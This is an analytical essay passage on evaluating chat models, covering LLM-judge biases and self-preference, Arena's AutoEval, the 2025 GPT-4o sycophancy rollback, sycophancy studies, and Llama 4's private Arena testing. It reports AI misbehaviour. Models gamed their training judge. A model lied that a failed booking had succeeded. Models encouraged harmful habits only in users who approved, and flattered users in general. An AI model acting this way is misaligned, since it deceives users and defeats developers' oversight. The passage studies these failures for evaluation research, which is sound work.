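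Newer judges still need these precautions. In October 2026 Google published a method for auditing LLM judges. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that the problems it lists include favouring longer answers, giving too much weight to formatting and scoring related models more highly.

### Judge scores and measured abilities

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models with the highest judge scores were also the most capable, which would make style bias matter less. They used SOS-Bench, a large collection of existing tests with more concrete measures of quality. They found that judges' preferences did not correlate with safety, world knowledge or instruction following, and that judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

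The result for knowledge is the least surprising, since a model learns most of its facts before preference training begins. The result for instruction following is more worrying, because developers use preference training partly to improve it and the judge is given the instruction. But a correlation across models can be weak even if a judge usually notices serious failures in individual answers. The finding is a good reason not to treat a judge score as a measure of general ability, though the score may still measure how pleasant the answers are to read.

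Asking a judge to apply explicit criteria does not necessarily solve the problem. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined how well a judge's marks on separate criteria explained its overall verdict on Arena-Hard, and found that judges departed severely from their scoring rubric. Developers therefore may not be able to tell from the rubric what the final score rewards.

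### Judges and their own answers

A judge may also have to compare its own answer with another model's. In September 2026 Arena reported that LLM judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people chose those answers. For example, if people chose a model's answer in 40% of comparisons, a judge choosing its own answer 70% more often would choose it in 68%.

A judge can favour its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this explanation on mathematics, factual and programming questions whose answers they could check. They had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others, showing each pair in both orders. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges and chose their own answers more often. When the largest Qwen 2.5 model chose its own answer to a mathematics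 question and exactly one of the two answers was correct, its choice was right 97% of the time.

When the model's own answer was wrong, however, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. This is compatible with most of its choices in its own favour being correct, because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 95 cases out of 100, and it chooses itself in 93 of those and in four of the other five. Then 96% of its choices in its own favour are correct, even though it rejects only one of its five wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found that writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced this harmful self-preference.

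Better answers can explain only part of Arena's figure, because people's votes already reflect any difference in quality they noticed. The judges could be right about things that voters missed, such as an error in a calculation. This may account for some of the gap, since crowd workers were poor at spotting planted errors.

A judge can also choose its own wrong answer simply because it doesn't know the right one. A fair test compares how often the judge accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts another model's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, and only 51% of the findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

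Not all models favour themselves. Yang and colleagues had 20 models choose between their own answers and rivals' answers of similar quality, meaning that two outside judges had scored them within a quarter of a point of each other out of ten. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured their rivals' and three favoured neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer most often, doing so in both presentation orders 74% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 least often, at 19%. When these two models judged pairs written by other models, each picked a given answer in both orders about 43% of the time. The outside judges were also language models, and their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66 with each other, so the answers were matched approximately in quality.

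Earlier Claude models may have behaved differently. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o overrated their own answers, and those of related models, relative to human ratings. Developers therefore have to measure self-preference for each judge, because they can't reliably predict it from the judge's maker or ability.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) suggests that one reason models favour their own text is that they recognise it. Fine-tuning that made models better at recognising their own text also strengthened their preference for it. But the leakage experiments show that judges can favour familiar habits without recognising which model they come from.

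### A reward model that predicts votes

Much of this criticism concerns general-purpose models that developers have asked to judge. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which instead uses a reward model trained on millions of Arena's votes. AutoEval has each new model answer real prompts from the site and scores its answers against other models' existing answers. It converts each difference in score into a probability of winning, then combines these simulated votes with people's votes on other models in the usual ranking formula.

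Arena says its text reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading LLM judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the advantage comes from difficult prompts where neither answer is better in every respect. General-purpose judges struggle with these, while a model trained on votes can learn which qualities people tend to prioritize.

Arena trained AutoEval's reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released after that, which is a much better test than checking it against old votes. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the later ranking from live votes. AutoEval can produce a ranking in under an hour.

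A high correlation is easier to achieve when some models are far better than others. For a developer choosing between two close candidates, Arena's results for pairs of models are more useful than the correlation. AutoEval picked the better model more than 90% of the time when the real gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. Below 5 points, the live votes could not separate the models either.

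Human votes are a somewhat unstable standard. Researchers from MIT and IBM changed the top model in an Arena dataset by removing two of 57,477 human votes, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. In a similar dataset with LLM judges, they had to remove nine of 49,938 verdicts, so the ranking was no more fragile with automatic judging.

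AutoEval is therefore a good way to get an early estimate of a model's Arena score. Arena labels the scores as automatic and updates them when enough people have voted. It has to keep retraining the reward model because users' expectations change and the differences between new models become subtler. But AutoEval predicts votes, so if voters favor longer answers or miss false claims, accurate predictions will reflect that.

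### Why agreement does not survive training

The later models in Arena's test were new to the reward model, but Arena does not say that anyone had trained them to raise the scores it gave. Such training changes which answers a judge has to assess, because it favors whatever the judge overrates. A developer who checks a judge on existing answers learns only how well it assesses what models write now. During training, an overrated answer that was rare at the start can become the most common one, as in Gans's three-answer example.

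Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, observed the difference in an experiment modelled on Gao's. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which reasoned before scoring, to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 fixed examples, then trained chat models against each judge. In the table, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

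| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of the chat models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate mark | 87.8 | Fell after an early rise |
| 14B, immediate mark, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell after an early rise |
| 4B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 85.1 | Fell after an early rise |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
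| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement failed when used for training, while a much smaller one with lower agreement appeared to succeed. Nearly all the chat models eventually received close to the maximum score from the judge used to train them, so that score did not reveal the failures. A KL penalty did not prevent them.

Even the apparent successes may not have been real, because LLM judges can give high scores to answers with no useful content. Strong judges that took no part in the training can do this too, so an automatic check by a second judge can miss the problem if both judges overrate the same thing.

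Arena has objected to treating Arena-Hard as a substitute for its live ranking. When critics reported that training on Arena data produced a large gain on Arena-Hard, Arena replied that a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an LLM was not representative of human voting. The two rankings can agree closely on existing models but differ on a model trained to do well on one of them.

Fresh votes provide a check that a fixed judge can't. In October 2026 Arena described training image generators on 5 million of its preference votes, combined with explicit scoring criteria. One of these, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place in the live ranking. New voters evidently liked its images, so the model had not merely exploited an error in a reward model. But the training data and the ranking both came from Arena's voters, so training would have taught the model any bias those voters share, and the same bias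 would have raised its rank.

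## User feedback in a deployed product: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Besides public votes and LLM judges, a company with a popular chatbot can use free feedback from its own users, who can rate each answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025 OpenAI added such feedback to the training of GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The updated model showed so much *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

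OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from the end of April, is a short apology that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called "relatively thin". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from 2 May, describes the training and testing in much more detail. Outsiders have few other sources. OpenAI had an obvious interest in how the public saw these events, but the second account admits a bad decision, which makes it more credible.

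### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, and the weight given to each shapes the final model. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe or helpful, and others measure whether users like it. The April update combined a number of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

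OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, but a hypothetical example shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.6. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, the honest reply still scores higher, by 1.06 to 0.98. Suppose another change in the update adds 0.1 to the flattering reply's score. Without the thumbs signal, the honest reply would still lead by 1.0 to 0.9. With both changes, the flattering reply scores higher, by 1.08 to 1.06, and training will make replies like it more common.

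The two accounts differ on the cause. In the first, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, it gave only an "early assessment" that several changes may have contributed, with user feedback "likely amplifying" the shift. Retraining the model with each change removed in turn would show which ones mattered, but OpenAI reported no such test in either account. The popular explanation, that thumbs-up feedback caused the shift, is therefore plausible but unproven.

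### The tests before release

OpenAI first tested the model offline on fixed sets of prompts covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and tracking their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. These users seemed to like it. Only the expert staff who talk to each new model before release raised doubts. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

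The agreement among the good results was weaker evidence for the update than it looked. Thumbs ratings were now part of the training reward as well as a measure in the A/B test, so the model could be expected to score well on them. Side-by-side choices and usage were measured separately, but they also depend on what pleases a user at the time. An offline mathematics test can measure mathematical ability accurately without detecting flattery, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discourage it.

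A cheap test for sycophancy had been public since October 2023, when Sharma, Tong and colleagues released a set of prompts called SycophancyEval with their paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In one part, a model comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, then does so again with a remark such as "I really like the poem" added to the prompt. In another, the model gives a correct answer and the next prompt is "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Yang and colleagues paid 4 cents an answer for LLM judging, and at that rate grading a thousand replies would cost about $40.

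Some parts of such a test might not have helped. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with the same model instructed to agree with users even at the expense of accuracy. After the phrase "I really like", the default model's comments became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that were not ties, compared with 90% for the sycophantic version. A developer using only that measure would have seen no deterioration. But when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the default model finished with 60% of its answers correct and the sycophantic version with 9%.

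OpenAI could also have asked the people in the A/B test whether the model was flattering them. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow normal distributions, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would exceed a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. These chatbots were designed to be very different, so the change from a product update would usually be harder to spot.

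### Withdrawal and changes

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI says the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

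OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour or personality problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. In its first account of the update, it had promised to revise how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

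The case shows that this kind of failure can pass the developer's ordinary tests and reach a mass-market product, but it provides very little evidence about how often that happens. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, and the public learned about this failure because it was conspicuous. A smaller increase in sycophancy could have passed the same tests unnoticed. Controlled studies provide better evidence about whether feedback generally favours agreement.

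### Agreement in preference data

Sharma and colleagues examined what people preferred in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness data that Anthropic had collected for its 2022 assistant. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

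In a test on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 preferred a reply that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic replies, because the corrections gave no explanation and each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

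Using this reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured, but some kinds increased during reinforcement learning with it. The language model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training had probably contributed too.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study by Meta researchers (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), makes the effect of preference data look weaker still. The researchers point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, and they graded both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time, the same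 as in Arena votes. The figure was only about 52% for Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values.

Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. But when Arena users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the preferred answer was more agreeable 23 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. In Community Alignment, this difference was slightly negative. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so they could not test whether a reward model would exaggerate the preference for agreement, as reward models had exaggerated the preference for length.

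An LLM judge's instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They chose 20 values likely to cause trouble and trained a small Llama model on criteria that either promoted or suppressed each one. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria promoted the value and 36.9% when they suppressed it. The difference was small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew throughout training.

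### Whether people like being agreed with

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. But they were also more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Two further experiments with written scenarios had similar results.

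The comparison was extreme. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, Cheng and colleagues say they told one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may simply dislike a chatbot that condemns them.

In a study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 participants had short conversations with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot. Of these, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

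But people do not want unlimited agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 participants make decisions on matters such as investments and public policy, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's initial leaning. For a version told to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points, and participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable. Weaker evidence suggested that they were also less keen to use it again.

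Naveed and Fain found a similar limit in a study where 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants rated the default version 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, and neither of two more sycophantic versions scored significantly better. A version that put accuracy ahead of agreement scored 3.76, but it may also have sounded colder, so its lower rating doesn't prove that people wanted to hear falsehoods.

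These results are consistent if approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of current chatbots, then levels off or falls. If so, developers can expect worse ratings when they make a model more candid, but may not get better ones by making it more sycophantic. The GPT-4o A/B test seems to conflict with the second prediction, but it covered the whole update, so users may have liked the fresher information or some other improvement, and OpenAI published no figures.

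The research also raises a problem for OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction, because a company that tracks only users' satisfaction with its chatbot could miss effects on the rest of their lives. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of their three chatbots or to a control group for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot kept rating its conversations as more helpful and felt increasingly understood by it. But they ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure.

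Users may also fail to notice that agreement has made an answer less informative. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers. An ordinary chatbot behaved much like one instructed to supply examples that confirmed the user's guess. Participants who saw random examples of the true rule discovered it 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as those using the ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found that chatbot advice improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer, so sycophantic advice can still be better than none.

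### Training on simulated thumbs

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to respond badly to news of an error, and after a few rounds of training the model told them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug abuse, and the model learned to encourage them.

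Real users would often rate such encouragement badly, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second experiment with only 2% of users approving of the encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Developers can't detect this behaviour from an average rating, because the users it harms give it a thumbs-up.

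Standard sycophancy tests also failed to detect the behaviour. In the 2% experiment, the trained model scored no differently from the original on tests from SycophancyEval. Mixing in conventional safety data had little effect, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model replaced the lie with something subtler, discouraging users from making the trip.

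The simulated users were built to reward bad behaviour, so these experiments cannot show how often real feedback would produce it. The GPT-4o update was milder and more visible than the failures in these experiments. OpenAI noticed within three days because the model flattered people generally. A model that flattered only a small, receptive minority might have stayed in use much longer.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

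Chat models remained sycophantic after the rollback. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from before April 2025, on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

There is little evidence that sycophancy has generally declined since then. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. In Naveed and Fain's test, the default GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated opinions on research questions 72% of the time, while an even-handed model would score about 50%. Anthropic studied real requests for personal guidance. In a passage Willison quoted in May 2026, it reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described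 these two subjects as exceptions.

Models now differ widely, however. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 of them about 3,300 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement, and the models gave it between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time. Several Claude models were close to zero, so a developer can nearly eliminate the behaviour on a test of this kind. The newest models tested were ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, and the results don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

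The same experiment is also relevant to memory, another change in the April update. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic and matched to the messages. A real memory system stores patchier information, so its effect may be smaller.

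## Audits of a public ranking: private testing, vote data and Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 and advertised one of the new models, Maverick, with an Arena score of 1417, which ranked second. But an "experimental" chat version had earned that score, and it was a different model from the Maverick that people could download. When Arena added the downloadable version to its ranking, it placed far lower.

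Arena responded on 8 April in a statement that Willison (2025) reposted. It said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also publicly released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and said it was updating its policies. When Arena later adjusted its ranking for emojis and tone, the experimental Maverick was among the models that fell.

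In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, and that Mark Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he was not a close witness, and he was leaving to start a company with a rival approach. But his remark is consistent with what Arena had said nine months earlier.

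Visitors preferred the answers from the experimental version of Llama 4, but the score misled people because Meta used it to promote a model that answered differently. This required no fake votes. The experimental version may also have been worse at other things, but outsiders could not download it to check.

### Twenty-seven private models

Meta had tried out versions other than the experimental Maverick on Arena's visitors. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sets of records covering 2 million battles (Arena's term for comparisons) and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded how the anonymous models answered when asked who they were.

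"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that read images, for a total of 43. A company could test several versions under code names, release one and leave the other scores unpublished. Arena's reply disputes much of the paper but not these counts.

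Both sides had something to gain. Many of the paper's authors, including the first, work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Others are at universities and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They disclose this and say they began the study because their own model, Aya Expanse, seemed to be in too few battles. At the time, Arena was turning from a research project into a company, and it now sells evaluations to the developers it ranks.

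### What luck adds to the best of many scores

A company that tests 27 versions and publishes only the highest score benefits from luck even if all 27 are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a chance error, and the highest of the 27 will usually have a large positive error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the published score will be 2.0 standard errors too high on average.

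How many points that is depends on the number of votes. For a model that meets rivals of about its own strength, ignoring ties, Arena's rating formula gives

standard error ≈ 347 / √(number of votes)

After 3,000 votes the standard error of a score is 6.3 points, so the best of 27 equal models would score about 13 points too high. The excess shrinks as people vote on the winner after its release, because the new votes don't have this bias and the score is roughly an average over all votes, old and new.

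| Equal versions tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, after 3,000 votes each | After 3,000 more votes on the winner | After 27,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 | 7.1 | 1.4 |

Arena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain falls to zero as new votes arrive. The rough formula gives 14 points, and ties, which make scores less noisy, could explain the difference. So Arena is right that luck adds little in the long run, but it matters more on launch day, when the company writes its announcement and a lead of 10 points can decide first place.

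Singh and colleagues give much larger figures. They write in a summary box that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, but in the main text that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena objected that the original plot was a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. The objection is fair, and the smaller figure also depends on an assumed spread. For the best of 20 versions to score 50 points above the average, the measured scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points, and nobody outside the companies knows how much their candidates differ.

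Cohere also tried the strategy on the live site. In March 2025 it submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, which is true, since the 95% margin on the difference is about 30 points. But the reply doesn't address the problem the test was meant to show, which is that a company free to choose would publish the higher score.

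Two different versions of Cohere's Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The 38-point difference is larger than its margin of error of about 34 points, so voters probably liked the higher-scoring version more.

### When the versions really differ

New votes correct for luck in a version's score, but they don't remove real differences between versions. Suppose a company has 27 versions whose true Arena scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each version gets 3,000 votes. The winner's measured score will average about 42 points above the group's mean. By the formula for a noisy proxy, about 38 of those points are real and 4 are luck, so later votes will lower the winner's score by about 4 points on average.

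Arena welcomes this, arguing that any sizeable gain "has to come from substantial model improvements" and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. In June 2025, LMArena similarly described code-named testing as helping developers learn what to release.

But the 38 points reflect a real difference only in what voters choose. Private testing works like best-of-n sampling, except that the company selects among whole models instead of answers, and Arena's visitors do the scoring instead of a reward model. The company will tend to release the most capable version if the versions differ mainly in ability, but if they differ mainly in the length, warmth and layout of their answers, it will tend to release the one whose style appeals to people who compare two answers and move on. Arena's calculation of 11 points does not address this, because it assumes that the versions'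 scores differ only by chance.

Luck also can't explain Llama 4's score. The best of 27 equally good models would have scored only about 13 points too high, but the downloadable Maverick ranked far below the experimental one. The customisation that Arena described is a much better explanation. Singh and colleagues could not see the private models' scores, so it remains unknown how much of the experimental model's score of 1417 came from training for voters' preferences and how much from choosing among the candidates.

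Arena changed its rules so that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. This rule would have covered Meta, but not a company that tested exactly 10 models. If those 10 models were equally good and the company published after 2,000 votes (Arena's earlier threshold), the best score would be about 12 points too high on average.

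### Two votes out of 57,477

Chance can decide first place even when nobody tests privately. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Checking every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking exactly. Removing two of the 57,477 votes in the Arena dataset moved first place from one GPT-4 version to another. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

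In both of the deciding votes, a GPT-4 version lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Upsets like these have the most influence because the Bradley–Terry formula weights each loss in proportion to the loser's predicted chance of winning. For a model with 5,000 votes, mostly against close rivals, removing a loss in a contest it had a 90% chance of winning raises its score by about 0.13 points, compared with about 0.07 for a loss in an even contest.

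At that rate, two removals can overturn a lead of about a quarter of a point at most, so the two versions of GPT-4 must have been almost tied, and their order was meaningless. This doesn't make the rest of the ranking unreliable. Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes, and removing two at random would almost never have changed the leader.

The same test gave a range of results for other rankings.

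| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena, images as input | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Basketball rankings were more fragile than most of the Arena rankings, even though they rest on the decisions of careful referees rather than the votes of hurried visitors. This kind of fragility depends heavily on how close the leaders are. Huang and colleagues attribute MT-Bench's robustness to its expert judges and carefully written questions. That may be right, but the dataset also contained only six models, and a wide gap between the top two would have made the ranking robust too.

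Arena publishes a confidence interval with each score and marks ties, which warns careful readers about small leads. Huang and colleagues found that even rankings based on these intervals could lose their sole leader when a few votes were removed. More votes would help, and Arena has collected many more since the GPT-4 era, but new models still start with few. In June 2026, for example, one new image model had 3,193 votes and a margin of error of ±10 points.

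People can also manipulate the ranking deliberately. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Min and colleagues (2025) in which a few hundred planted votes, among 1.7 million, significantly changed the top ranks. That would be adversarial Goodhart in its simplest form, since the attacker wouldn't need to change a model.

### Whether the rules were public

Singh and colleagues accused Arena of an "unstated policy" that let a few favoured companies test many versions privately. Arena answered that it had published its policy on unreleased models on 1 March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. Arena was open about private testing in general, and in April 2025 it publicly celebrated more than 300 pre-release tests.

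The policy was less clear about whether providers could test many versions at once. In its reply, Arena promised that a future policy "will explicitly state" that every provider may do so, which suggests that the existing one did not. Cohere's models had been on the site since March 2024, but its researchers say they learned of the practice only when they questioned the organisers that November. A small lab that never asked might not have found out.

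Arena also pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But some of those nine were tested as part of the audit itself, and Singh and colleagues say Cohere had tested nothing privately before the audit.

The remaining criticism is narrower than secret favouritism but still serious. Companies could make many attempts and show the public only one, and readers of the ranking could not tell how many attempts a company had made. Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and set a public limit on simultaneous tests, such as three per company. In its reply, Arena committed to neither proposal and said it had always published results only for publicly available models.

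### Unequal shares of the data

Private tests also give companies data. When a company serves its own model to Arena, it receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Cohere's share of all prompts rose from 5.9% with one version on the site to 19.4% with three.

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. They estimated that the 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%, and that another 41 models they classed as fully open-source had received 8.9%.

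Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own as 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about what counts as open. The paper's two groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number. The paper's estimate therefore holds up, but quoting only the 8.9% would make the imbalance look much worse than it is.

Part of the imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. At the peak, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in 34% of a day's battles, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because visitors enjoy the site more that way. This is reasonable for a free chat service, but it gives the most data to companies that are already ahead, so an outsider can't distinguish it from favouritism by looking only at each company's share of battles.

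Retiring models had a similar effect. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing. The same was true of 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

Retiring models might also distort the ranking, because a retired model keeps a score from an earlier mix of prompts. If visitors later ask more questions in Russian, a retired model that is good at Russian can't benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two types of task and found that retiring one halfway through changed the final order of all four. They chose the win probabilities themselves, so the result shows that distortion is possible but doesn't measure its size on Arena.

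### Training on Arena conversations

Arena data is especially useful to a company if prompts repeat from one month to the next, and to some extent they do. Among the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere, 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or about 9% counting near-duplicates.

To test how much Arena data helps in training, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 166,000 examples each. They varied only the share of examples that came from Arena and took the rest from Cohere's own training data. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

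| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

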